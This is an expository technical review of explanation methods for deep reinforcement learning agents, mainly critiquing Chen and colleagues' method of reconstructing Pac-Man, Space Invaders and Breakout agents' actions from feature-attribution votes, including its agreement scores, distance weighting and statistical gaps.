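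*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argued that Shapley values of a value function relate to neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance, and that those of a policy explain its decisions but not how well it performs. In their 2025 framework, the researchers now accept prediction as a target in its own right, but they maintain that none of the earlier work explained outcomes. More recent methods still mostly explain behaviour or prediction. *ReShap* and *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) both attribute the policy's output. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the critic's value, with a choice between on-manifold averages and averages that treat the missing features as independent of the known ones.

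| Target | What the scores divide up | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Probability or choice of an action | Beechey and colleagues; *ReShap*; SILVER |
| Value | Predicted return | Beechey and colleagues; SHAP-guided actor-critic |
| Performance | Return actually obtained | Beechey and colleagues |

Only the action scores are directly relevant to why an agent acted as it did. The performance scores show which information was useful, and the agent's owner may care more about that.

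### People read stories into the maps

Researchers still have to interpret even an accurate saliency map, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how they did so. It started from 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map: gradient saliency, the blur method, object masking, and maps from attention layers built into the agent's network. Eleven of these papers used the maps to support a total of 46 claims about how an agent behaved. All 46 claims treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

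Some of the claims are hard to take seriously as hypotheses. One is that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when the bright area moves from the cars to the mileage counter. Another is that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest notices a diver but mistakes it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could ever disprove this. Greydanus and colleagues make eight claims, all untested. In one case, a Pong agent often won with a shot its opponent couldn't return, and the map was bright on the agent's own paddle but almost dark on the ball. They concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of actions. That may well be right, and sticky actions would have tested it directly.

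Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, each of the form "certain objects are salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour". They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets an experimenter edit the game state, for example by moving an enemy. The game then draws the new frame, so the frame contains no smudges or grey squares. For each edit, they computed gradient, blur and object maps of an actor-critic agent.

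The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, the gaps in the brick wall that let the ball bounce behind it. The map was bright on a tunnel, and tunnelling is one of the best-known strategies attributed to Atari agents. If the agent had learned about tunnels in general, the bright spot should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the spot faded as the tunnel moved left and grew stronger as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern, nor did mirroring the scene. The brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

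The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player's own figure. The claim was that the agent uses the score as a guide to its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers, and averaged 50 runs of 1,000 time steps. The agent's reward suffered to different degrees, often because it died early, but the brightness of the score stayed close to its usual course. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was between 0.04 and 0.27. (The main text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, while the appendix gives three of the four p-values below 0.001. They are weak in any case.)

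This result partly supports saliency maps. The maps suggested that the score mattered to the agent, which a human player would hardly have guessed, and altering the score did hurt the agent's play. But the attempt to infer how the agent used the score from its brightness on the maps failed.

The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies lit up on the maps as they came close. Over 1,000 frames, the object maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, with correlations from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies, the correlations were all within 0.07 of zero. The blur maps did show a weak relation in the expected direction for all five enemies during normal play, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32, but under intervention it remained detectable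 for only one of them. Moving an enemy closer therefore did not reliably make it brighter on either kind of map.

None of the three claims held up as stated. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but can't establish them. Two of the three tested claims in their survey fit this conclusion. Raghuram Annasamy and Katia Sycara suspected from their maps that a Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside its usual path. The agent passed the pellet without eating it. When the formation of ships in Space Invaders was changed in a similar way, the agent also repeated its old strategy.

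The best evidence that feature attribution can work on agents comes from an experiment by Greydanus and colleagues in which they knew beforehand what the saliency maps should reveal. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame that encoded an expert agent's action, and trained new agents to predict that action. Control agents got random pixels instead. The two kinds of agent looked the same in play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The researchers also showed 31 students clips of both agents playing Breakout and asked which one had the more robust strategy. Eleven chose the control agent after watching the plain clips, and 18 did after seeing the same clips with saliency maps. The improvement is real but modest, and some of it may come from watching twice. The agent trained with the hint also relied on a single conspicuous cue in a place where nothing else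 was going on, which is much easier to interpret than a highlighted tunnel through the bricks.

Atrey and colleagues' tests also have limits. They trained agents for only two games, and a bright spot could fail to follow a tunnel for two reasons. The map may be misleading, or it may accurately show an agent that learned to use tunnels on one side of the screen but not tunnels in general. Either would refute the claim that the agent aims at tunnels, but only the first would be a fault of the map. Chen and colleagues cite these experiments as a reason not to rely on the viewer at all. They require an explanation to give the same prediction of the agent's action no matter who uses it, so a fixed rule has to turn the scores into an action.

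## Reconstructing an action from feature scores

Chen and colleagues use a vote as their fixed rule. They score every feature for every action and label each feature with the action for which it scores highest. They then leave out or give less weight to features far from the agent, and count the labels that remain. They predict that the agent will take the action with the most labels.

Chen and colleagues posted the paper in September 2020 as *Towards Behavior-Level Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and had revised and renamed it *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* by February 2021. The new title refers to the action reconstruction function, $\hat f: \mathcal{S} \to \mathcal{A}$, which takes a state and returns an action, just as the agent does. Anyone can therefore check its output against the agent's action, which isn't possible with a saliency map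 because it doesn't predict an action.

Reconstructing an action from feature scores gives a simpler path from the features to the action than the agent's own network. It isn't meant for prediction, since the scores come from running that network on the current state, and the network already outputs the action. The value of the reconstruction depends on whether people can follow it and whether the network does anything similar.

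### Three requirements, and the case against LIME

Chen and colleagues call their requirement of a fixed rule user-invariance. They also require that the same construction work for any network architecture and training routine (implementation-invariance), and that its output depend more on features with higher reachability, meaning those the agent can more readily interact with at the moment.

User-invariance is guaranteed only when users choose the same settings. They decide what counts as a feature, how to measure reachability and how sharply to discount for it, and these decisions can change the predicted action. Saliency maps lack even this limited guarantee, since two people can read the same map differently.

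Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input, was an obvious candidate. They reject it because it takes more computation than the attribution methods and because the altered copies may not be states that the game can produce. In that case, the fitted model describes how the network behaves outside the game.

Their point about computation has some support. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) ran LIME on agents for four Atari games and found it slow. It also had so many possible settings, including the method for cutting the frame into patches, that Huber and colleagues could tune it on only ten states. They used only settings that took at most three seconds per map. At that rate, the 6,000 frames that Chen and colleagues used for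 most of their games would take up to five hours per game, which is inconvenient but feasible.

The objection about impossible states is stronger, but it also applies to occlusion, which Chen and colleagues recommended. Occlusion alters states less, since it removes one feature at a time while LIME blanks out random subsets. The altered states can even look natural. Huber and colleagues point out that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so painting an object black effectively deletes it. A Breakout screen with one brick blacked out looks like one where the ball has just knocked that brick out. A Pac-Man maze with a ghost missing probably looks less natural.

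Chen and colleagues also cite work by Chih-Kuan Yeh and others, who showed that many attribution methods besides gradient saliency amount to fitting a linear model to a particular set of altered inputs. The remaining step is to get from the scores to an action.

### From scores to labels

Write $g(s, a)_i$ for the attribution score of feature $i$ with respect to action $a$. A behaviour-level attribution replaces all of a feature's scores with the name of the action that got the highest one:

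$$G(s)_i = \arg\max_a \; g(s, a)_i.$$

Chen and colleagues expect that a pellet north of Pac-Man will usually get the label "north", and that a ghost in the same place will get "south". With occlusion, computing the labels takes no more computation than making a map for a single action, because every run of the network outputs values for all the actions. A gradient method needs a separate backward pass for each action.

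The definition gives every input a label, and the grid version of Pac-Man has 2,640 inputs (20 by 11 tiles, six kinds of game element, two successive frames). In practice, Chen and colleagues use far fewer, and their main Pac-Man results count only the food. For the Atari games, where the input is an image, they treat whole objects as features. They locate the objects in Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders by template matching, which compares a small picture of the object with every part of the frame, and the bricks in Breakout with a window of fixed size.

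The only features are the invader ships in Space Invaders and the bricks in Breakout. The ball in Breakout therefore has no label, although most people would call it the main reason to move the paddle. It still affects the result indirectly, because it is on the screen when the network scores each brick. But an explanation that includes only bricks will leave out an important reason for the paddle's movement.

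Chen and colleagues compute the scores for occlusion and the gradient methods from the softmax probabilities. Their grid Pac-Man agent is a DQN, so they had to add the softmax themselves. Their Atari agents, from Greydanus's published code, are actor-critics, which output action probabilities themselves.

To see what a label means, suppose that with a pellet present, the agent's probabilities are 0.60 for west, 0.20 for north, 0.10 for east and 0.10 for south. Without the pellet, they are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The pellet's occlusion scores are the differences: +0.25 for west, −0.10 for north, −0.10 for east and −0.05 for south. The pellet is therefore labelled "west".

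These four scores add up to zero, and they always will. The probabilities sum to 1 whether or not the pellet is there, so

$$\sum_a \Big[P(a \mid s) - P(a \mid s_{-i})\Big] = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

If removing a feature changes anything, at least one action has a positive score, so the highest score is positive. The label therefore names an action that the feature makes more likely, even when the feature is a ghost that makes every move worse. Chen and colleagues don't derive this, but it gives their labels a precise meaning.

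Labels based on raw Q values have a similar property, which is less obvious. Let $\Delta_a$ be the drop in the Q value of action $a$ when feature $i$ is removed. Substituting this into the softmax gives

$$\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(a \mid s_{-i})} = \frac{e^{\Delta_a}}{\sum_b P(b \mid s_{-i})\, e^{\Delta_b}}.$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every action, so the feature multiplies the probability of the action with the highest raw score by the largest factor. The probability-based label is instead the action whose probability rises by the largest amount.

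The difference between raw and probability-based scores matters when a feature improves a very poor action. Take three actions with Q values of 1, 1 and −4 without the feature and 3, 1 and 0 with it. The raw scores are 2, 0 and 4, so the raw label is the third action, even though its probability rises only from 0.3% to 4.2%. The first action's probability rises from 50% to 84%, so the probability-based label is the first action. A vote over raw labels can therefore include many votes for actions that the agent would almost never take. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better reconstructions from probabilities, an advantage that their appendix describes mainly for occlusion.

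Gradients of the probabilities also sum to zero across the actions, and each already compares one action with the rest. In 2022, Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang proposed the same kind of contrastive comparison, weighted towards the likelier alternatives, to explain why an image classifier prefers one class to the others. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge repeated their experiments in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025). When they changed pixels slightly in the direction of the contrastive gradients, both the probability of the target class and the classifier's accuracy rose. Following the plain gradients mainly raised the class's raw score. The experiments used photographs, not games, but the algebra is the same for an agent.

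Huber and colleagues draw a similar distinction for DQNs. A Q value combines how good the state is with how good the action is, so they tested saliency methods on each separately. The methods' performance differed considerably between the two.

### What the labels look like

Chen and colleagues first compare the labels by eye, showing the food within four steps of the agent in a Pac-Man state where it goes west. With occlusion or SARFA, all the food to the west gets the label "west", and the food to the north gets "north". With gradient saliency, integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, some pellets get the label of a move that wouldn't let Pac-Man eat them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the labels from occlusion and SARFA are more reasonable. That may well be right, but user-invariance was meant to get rid of this kind of judgement, which relies on already assuming that the agent goes for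 nearby food.

SARFA's labels get worse towards the end of a game. When little food is left, some pellets close to Pac-Man get directions other than the one the agent takes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the relevance term $K$ becomes dominant, but don't know why the amount of food should affect it.

One possible cause, which they don't mention, is the formula for the SARFA score, $2K\Delta p/(K + \Delta p)$. Puri and colleagues designed SARFA to score a feature for the chosen action, but labelling requires a score for every action. The changes in probability sum to zero, so $\Delta p$ must be negative for some actions. If it falls below $-K$, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the score is positive and often large.

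Suppose that with a pellet to the west, the agent's probabilities are 0.90 for west, 0.05 for east, 0.03 for north and 0.02 for south, and that without it they would be 0.05, 0.75, 0.10 and 0.10. The pellet's SARFA score is 0.85 for west and 1.38 for east, so it gets the label "east" even though it makes that move less likely. This can only happen when removing a feature changes the probabilities a great deal, which is more likely for one of the last pellets in the maze than for one among dozens. Replacing negative values of $\Delta p$ with zero would avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues' definition doesn't include this step, but their code may.

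### Distance as a measure of reachability

Labels alone give the far corner of the maze as much weight as the tile next to the agent. Reachability is meant to correct this. It is a function $r$ that assigns a non-negative number to every feature in a state.

Chen and colleagues' terminology is confusing. They require the output to depend more on features "with higher reachability scores", so a pellet next to Pac-Man should score higher than one across the maze. But in all three games, the $r$ they compute is a distance, or something like one, so the nearest features have the lowest values. The formulas for the vote only make sense if lower values mean nearer features. A reader who followed the definition in words would keep exactly the features that the method is supposed to drop.

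| Game | How Chen and colleagues compute $r$ | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Horizontal plus vertical distance, $\lVert p - q_i \rVert_1$ | The agent moves along the grid, at most one unit per time step |
| Space Invaders | Straight-line distance, $\lVert p - q_i \rVert_2$ | An attack is likelier when an invader is closer |
| Breakout | 1 plus the number of bricks between the agent and the brick | The ball bounces off the first brick it hits |

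Here $p$ is the agent's position and $q_i$ is the feature's. Chen and colleagues say that these measures are the most intuitive choices, not the only or best ones. The Pac-Man measure ignores walls, so a pellet two tiles away on the other side of a wall has $r = 2$ even if Pac-Man needs ten steps to get there. The length of the shortest open path would measure reachability better.

Their evidence for the Pac-Man measure is the test in which they altered all the features at one distance together. When that distance was large, the agent's action seldom changed. This evidence is better than an appeal to common sense because it comes from the agent's behaviour.

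The test doesn't separate how much each feature influences the action from how many features there are at each distance. On an open grid of 20 by 11 tiles, an agent in the middle has 20 tiles at distance 5 and only 2 at distance 15. (Walls would lower both numbers.) Changes at distance 15 might rarely affect the action partly because there are so few tiles to change. Conversely, only four tiles lie at distance 1, so if changing them often changes the action, each must matter a good deal. Dividing by the number of features at each distance would make the comparison fairer.

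The test also directly measures whether a feature affects the action, while distance is only a proxy for this. One could weight each feature by how often altering it changes the action, instead of using a hand-written $r$. That would take more runs of the network, but if an agent reacted to something far away for a bad reason, the explanation would still include it.

### Counting the labels

Chen and colleagues give two ways of combining the labels. $\lambda$-local action reconstruction counts only the features within a distance $\lambda$:

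$$\hat f_\lambda(G(s)) = \arg\max_a \; \big|\{\, i : r(s)_i \le \lambda,\; G(s)_i = a \,\}\big|.$$

Every label inside the limit counts as one, and every label outside it counts as nothing. Kernel action reconstruction replaces this sharp limit with a weight that falls off smoothly:

$$\hat f_k(G(s)) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, G(s)_i = a} k\big(r(s)_i, b\big), \qquad k(r, b) = e^{-(r-b)^2}.$$

The constant $b$ is the distance at which a label has the most weight. Chen and colleagues set it to 0, so the weight shrinks steadily as the distance grows. They have not explored other kernels. Their kernel takes less computation than the sharp limit, which requires trying many values of $\lambda$ to find a good one.

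An example with six labelled features shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose one feature at distance 1 is labelled "north", two at distance 2 are labelled "west", and three at distance 5 are labelled "east". The table lists the kernel twice, once with the raw distances and once with the distances divided by 29, the largest possible distance on the Pac-Man grid (19 steps across plus 10 up or down).

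| Method | North | West | East | Predicted action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, $\lambda = 1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | North |
| Count, $\lambda = 2$ | 1 | 2 | 0 | West |
| Count, $\lambda = 5$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | East |
| Kernel, raw distances | 0.37 | 0.04 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | North |
| Kernel, distances divided by 29 | 1.00 | 1.99 | 2.91 | East |

Every row has the same state and labels, but the prediction is north, west or east depending on settings outside the network. Chen and colleagues intend the prediction to depend on $\lambda$. They try different values and look for the one whose predictions match the agent's actions most often, so the best $\lambda$ is a finding about the agent.

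Chen and colleagues say that they divide $\lambda$ by the largest possible distance in each game, which puts $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, but they don't say whether they also divide the distances that go into the kernel. The last two rows show that this choice can reverse the prediction, and the weights show that the two versions are very different methods.

With raw distances, one label at distance 1 has as much weight as 20 labels at distance 2, where there are only eight tiles. One label at distance 2 has as much weight as about 148 at distance 3, where there are twelve tiles. So with at most one pellet per tile, the nearest pellets always determine the result, and those further out can only break a tie. With scaled distances, a label ten steps away still has 89% of the weight of one right beside the agent, and a label at the maximum distance has 37%, so the score is close to a plain count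 over the whole maze. Scaling the distances would therefore change someone's description of the agent from one that responds to whatever is nearest to one that takes in the entire board.

There is indirect evidence that Chen and colleagues scaled the distances for the image-based games. If the distances were in raw pixels, an object 28 pixels away would have a weight of $e^{-784}$, which rounds to zero in double-precision arithmetic. In many frames of Space Invaders, every weight might then be zero, leaving nothing to compare. Whether they scaled the distances for the grid version of Pac-Man is still unclear, because those distances are small whole numbers and both versions of the kernel would work.

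The definitions also contain no rule for ties, which should be common. Late in a Pac-Man game there may be no food within four steps, so every action has a count of zero for $\lambda = 4$. A feature that affects no action scores zero for all of them, so it has no clear label. Standard programming libraries break ties by returning the first action in the list. If Chen and colleagues' code relies on this, the reconstruction favours whichever direction they listed first.

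### What a vote throws away

Only distance can give one label more weight than another, so the size of the score behind a label has no effect once the label is assigned. Chen and colleagues don't discuss this loss of information, but a simple example shows that it can reverse the prediction even for an agent that is easy to explain.

Suppose an agent chooses between left and right, and its Q values are sums of contributions from three features, all at the same distance. One feature adds 10 to the Q value of left, and the other two each add 1 to the Q value of right. The agent goes left because 10 is greater than 2. But one feature is labeled "left" and two are labeled "right", so the vote predicts right. No choice of $\lambda$ or kernel can correct this prediction, because all three features have the same $r$.

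Using probabilities doesn't help either. Removing the large feature lowers the probability of left from 0.9997 to 0.12, so its score for left is 0.88. Removing one of the small features lowers the probability of right by about 0.0002. The large feature's score is roughly 4,000 times a small one's, and the labels are the same as before.

The same problem arises in the design of agents. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, split an agent into several subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent reports a Q value for every possible action, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the largest total Q value. They argue that this has advantages over designs in which the subagents only recommend actions. A behaviour-level attribution is a set of recommendations, one per feature, and it has the same weakness as those designs because it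 can't record that one feature matters far more than another.

Chen and colleagues introduce reachability because distant features often have misleadingly high scores. In a vote, distant features would be a problem even if their scores were accurate and tiny. Without a distance limit, a pellet at the far end of the maze that shifts a probability by one part in ten thousand counts as much as one right next to Pac-Man. So $\lambda$ also makes up for information that the labelling step throws away.

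An alternative to counting labels is to add up the scores for each action. For the linear agent, this gives 10 for left and 2 for right, which correctly predicts left. With integrated gradients, this reconstruction would be correct for any network in every state, apart from small numerical errors. By completeness, the scores for an action sum to the network's output for that action minus its output at the baseline. Adding the baseline output back gives the network's output for each action, and the agent prefers the action with the largest output.

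A reconstruction that left nothing out would also be useless as an explanation, since it would only cut the network's output into 2,640 pieces and put them back together. To be informative, a reconstruction has to omit something. Chen and colleagues omit the sizes of the scores and most of the features, which leaves a simple rule: the agent moves in the direction that most of the nearby food indicates. But when a vote based on integrated gradients predicts the wrong action, the scores may still have contained the information needed to predict the right one.

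*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* extends SILVER, an earlier method for agents with two actions, to agents with more. It starts from one list of Shapley values per state, sorts these lists into as many clusters as there are actions, and looks for points on the boundaries between the clusters. With two actions, a state's position relative to the boundary is supposed to be enough to predict the agent's action. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs of clusters. A state can lie near several clusters at once, and its distance from each no longer indicates the action. The new version therefore runs the agent's network on each boundary state and uses the action it outputs as the label.

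Chen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping a separate score for every action, so each feature has its own label without any clustering. However, they have to set the rule for combining the labels by hand. Only the attribution method and $\lambda$ are fitted to the agent's actual choices.

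## How often the reconstructed action matches the agent's

Chen and colleagues judge a reconstruction by its agreement, the share of states in which the vote names the action that the agent itself prefers:

$$L(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{I}\Big[\arg\max_a Q(s,a) = \hat f(G(s))\Big].$$

Here $G(s)$ is the list of labels, one per feature, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An agreement of 0.66 therefore means that the reconstructed action matches the agent's in 66 states out of 100. In *Explanation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a short summary of the paper's first version, Chen calls an earlier form of the measure λ-alignment.

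The states come from games the agent plays, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often the agent encounters it. A Pac-Man agent spends much of its time running along corridors. A vote could score well there and still fail at junctions, where the agent has more choices.

The formula also assumes a Q-network, and the paper studies Q-networks, according to its main text. But the Atari agents that Chen and colleagues used were actor-critics, so "the agent's action" could mean either the most probable action or the one that the agent sampled. Suppose that an agent's most probable action has an average probability of 60%. A vote that always picked this action would score 100% under the first meaning but only 60% under the second. A score of 46% looks much better if the maximum is 60% than if it is 100%.

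Agreement can also be too strict, because it counts a reconstructed action as a complete miss even when it would have the same effect as the agent's. In Breakout, the fire button does nothing while the ball is in play, so "fire" and "do nothing" have the same effect. In Space Invaders, the player can have only one shot in the air at a time, so "left" and "left and fire" have the same effect until that shot lands.

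### The scores

Chen and colleagues collected 7,419 frames from 30 matches of grid Pac-Man, and 6,000 frames from 20 matches of each of the three image games (Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout). They also tested a second Ms. Pac-Man agent, whose network has a built-in attention mechanism, to compare their vote with an earlier method of predicting that agent's actions.

In each setting, labels were made with gradient saliency, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion and SARFA, then combined with either the distance limit λ or the kernel. The main table reports the highest agreement across attribution methods and, for the distance limit, across all values of λ.

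| Setting | Agreement with the best limit | Best λ | Best method | Agreement with the kernel | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Pac-Man | 66% | 0.15 | Occlusion | 68% | Occlusion |
| Image Pac-Man | 37% | 0.27 | Occlusion | 31% | Occlusion |
| Image Pac-Man, attention agent | 39% | 0.58 | Occlusion | 30% | Occlusion |
| Space Invaders | 34% | 0.01 | Gradient saliency | 31% | SmoothGrad |
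| Breakout | 46% | 0.60 | Occlusion | 33% | Occlusion |

The vote matches the agent's action about two-thirds of the time on the grid, but less than half the time on images. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the features, which are better defined on the grid. A pellet there is a 1 in a known cell, while in an image it has to be found by template matching. That probably matters, but the grid agent also has a different kind of network and fewer actions to choose from, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

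Occlusion performs best in eight of the ten comparisons, and Chen and colleagues recommend it for approximating an agent's behaviour. They suspect that the gradient methods do worse because integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average over inputs that the game would never produce. In the two Space Invaders comparisons, however, gradient saliency and SmoothGrad perform best, even though SmoothGrad adds random noise to the screen and should have the same problem.

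Chen and colleagues also say that the kernel that needs less computation causes no significant loss of agreement. This is true on the grid, where agreement is slightly higher, and arguably in Space Invaders. But agreement drops by 13 points in Breakout and by 9 with the attention agent. Part of the gap may come from tuning, because the kernel has no λ to adjust, but a user who picked it for Breakout would still get a much worse reconstruction.

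### What guessing would score

A score of 37% means one thing with two possible actions and another with nine. Grid Pac-Man has four moves. In the standard versions of the Atari games, Breakout has four actions (do nothing, fire, left and right), Space Invaders has six and Ms. Pac-Man has nine, which include the diagonals. To put the scores on one scale, let $c$ be the score of uniform guessing and compute

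$$\frac{L - c}{1 - c},$$

the fraction of the distance from guessing to a perfect match that the vote covers.

| Setting | Actions | Uniform guessing | Agreement with the best limit | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Pac-Man | 4 | 25% | 66% | 55% |
| Image Pac-Man | 9 | 11% | 37% | 29% |
| Image Pac-Man, attention agent | 9 | 11% | 39% | 31% |
| Space Invaders | 6 | 17% | 34% | 21% |
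| Breakout | 4 | 25% | 46% | 28% |

Every score is well above uniform guessing, so the labels carry some information about the action. Breakout had the best raw score of the image games but is no better than Ms. Pac-Man. With the kernel, it covers only 11% of the distance.

But uniform guessing is a weak baseline, because agents don't use their actions equally often. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) report that three of the nine actions made up nearly 65% of their Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves, so the most frequent action must have made up more than a fifth. If its share was 40%, a rule that always predicted that action would have beaten both image Pac-Man scores in the table. A rule that repeats the agent's previous action might do better still, since an agent in a corridor mostly keeps going. Chen and colleagues report neither baseline, though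 both would take a few minutes to compute from the recorded matches.

This matters most for the image games, where the scores are between 34% and 46%. On the grid, a constant prediction could reach 66% only if the agent moved in the same direction in two thirds of frames, which is hard in a maze. Predicting that the agent repeats its previous move is a stronger baseline there.

### How precise the scores are

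There are no confidence intervals either. If the 6,000 frames were independent, the usual formula for a proportion would give a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way for a score of 39%. But consecutive frames of a game are nearly identical, and an agent that gets into a strange position may stay there for a while. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. With $m$ frames per match and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two frames of the same match, the variance grows by a factor of

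$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

Matches average 300 frames, so a correlation of only 0.05 between frames from the same match would make the variance 16 times as large and the margin of error four times as large, or about 5 points. The real correlation is unknown, but differences of two or three points between scores could easily be noise.

Picking the best λ also inflates the scores, because Chen and colleagues chose λ and the attribution method on the same frames that they used to report agreement. A combination could score highest on those frames just by luck. If ten combinations all had a true agreement of 30% and independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the highest score would average about 34%. The real inflation would be smaller, because all the combinations run on the same frames and so share some of their errors. Choosing λ on ten matches and reporting the score on the other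 ten would have removed the inflation.

A more basic problem is that the paper's two sets of results don't fully match. The appendix breaks the scores down by attribution method, and its best scores should equal those in the main table, but they differ for three settings.

| Setting | Main table | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Image Pac-Man | 37% | 40% |
| Image Pac-Man, attention agent | 39% | 33% |
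| Space Invaders | 34% | 38% |

Despite these differences, reconstructions on images are weak overall. The difference for the attention agent matters most, because the claim that the vote beats earlier work depends on that agent.

The paper by Chen and colleagues probably never went through peer review, which might have caught the mismatch. Its preprint record lists no journal or conference, and the computer science bibliography DBLP lists it as a preprint under the original title. It is unclear whether anyone else has repeated or extended the experiments. The first author, Xuan Chen, worked on explainable reinforcement learning for a master's degree that ended in December 2020, and moved to AI security for a doctorate the following year.

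### The comparison with attention

Chen and colleagues compare their vote with a score of 31% for the attention agent. This is the highest figure Annasamy and Sycara reported for their agent (30.76%, averaged over five rounds of play). So the vote's advantage is 8 points in the main table and 2 in the appendix. The kernel version, at 30%, has no advantage.

The two methods also differ in how much they use the agent's network when predicting its action. Annasamy and Sycara's network compares each screen with stored patterns, 20 for every action. They used a decoder to turn each pattern into a picture, and then predicted the agent's action from how closely the current screen resembled each picture. The 180 pictures stay the same for the whole game, and once they are made, the prediction doesn't use the agent's network. Chen and colleagues' vote runs the network again on every new state, with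 one object after another removed, before predicting the agent's action. This extra access very likely raises the vote's match rate by a few points.

Annasamy and Sycara wanted to test whether the decoded pictures were faithful to what the network had stored, not to predict actions as well as possible. The result depended heavily on the decoder. With other decoders, agreement on the colour version of the game fell to between 17% and 30%. With smaller, grey frames, agreement was only 20% even with the best decoder.

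They would not have welcomed a very high score, writing that an agreement of 80% to 90% would have suggested that the network was memorising arrangements of objects from training. This follows from how their measure works, since a close resemblance to a stored picture would then be enough to determine the action. A high score for Chen and colleagues' vote would not suggest memorisation, although both papers call their measure "agreement".

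### Does the best λ show how far the agent looks?

Except in Space Invaders, the best λ is not close to 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues conclude that a trained agent bases its decisions on features within a "perceptional horizon" and that the best λ suggests how far into the future it sees. The largest distance on the grid is 29 steps, so λ = 0.15 corresponds to about four steps. The agent would then consider more than the nearest pellet but less than the entire maze.

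An agent without any horizon can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent always heads for the nearest pellet, however far away it is, and that this pellet is 1 step away in half of all states, 3 steps away in 30% and 8 steps away in 20%. With a limit of 1, the vote is right in the first half and amounts to a random guess among four moves in the rest, for a total of 62.5%. With a limit of 3, there are pellets to count in 80% of the states, although other pellets will sometimes outvote the nearest one. If that happens in a tenth of the states with a pellet 1 step away, the total is 45 + 30 + 5 = 80%. With a limit of 8, there is always a pellet to count, but the others outvote the nearest one much more often because there are more of them, and the total might drop to 70%. The best limit here is 3 because of how the pellets are spread out, even though the agent would cross the whole maze for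 one.

The kernel's result on the grid is also evidence against the horizon. Depending on whether Chen and colleagues scaled the distances, the kernel either depends almost entirely on the nearest pellets or comes close to a plain count over the maze. They reject both descriptions of the agent, but one of them matches the agent's moves slightly more often than the four-step limit does.

They say the horizon agrees with the way Q-learning trains an agent, but the training objective gives no reason to expect a limit near four steps. Discounting reduces the value of distant rewards only gradually. With this agent's discount factor of 0.95, a reward four steps away keeps 81% of its value, and one about 14 steps away keeps half.

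In Space Invaders, the best λ is so small that the vote may have had no labels to count in most frames. If the distances are in pixels and the maximum is the diagonal of the 210 by 160 screen, λ = 0.01 includes only invaders less than 3 pixels from the player's cannon. An invader that close has practically landed, which ends the game. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the agent only needs to eliminate the closest enemies to survive, but even those are usually much further away. With no labels, all the actions are tied, and if the code always returns the same one, the 34% is the share of frames in which the agent preferred that action. The distances may be on another scale, and then this objection fails, but the result needs checking before it is used as evidence of the agent's strategy.

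The λ values are hard to compare across games because each game has its own measure of distance, and in Breakout a brick behind two others isn't obviously further in the future. They can be compared fairly within Ms. Pac-Man, where the best value is 0.27 for one agent and 0.58 for the other. Either the attention agent does look twice as far, or agreement changes so little with λ that the best value means little. Plots of agreement against λ, with error bars, would help settle this.

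### Watching an agent learn

Researchers can also use agreement to follow an agent through training. Chen and colleagues trained four DQNs on grid Pac-Man for different lengths of time, and the four won 0%, 8%, 49% and 90% of 100 test matches. An untrained fifth network with random weights served as a baseline. For each network, they made labels with occlusion and plotted agreement against λ separately for each kind of feature, including food, ghosts and scared ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for extra points.

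The agent that never won already had about as much agreement on ghosts as the well-trained agents, and more than the untrained network, but its agreement on food lagged behind. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent learns to survive by avoiding ghosts before it learns to win by eating food. Agreement on scared ghosts rose as the win rate went from 0% to 90%, and they interpret this as evidence that the agent gradually learns to eat them.

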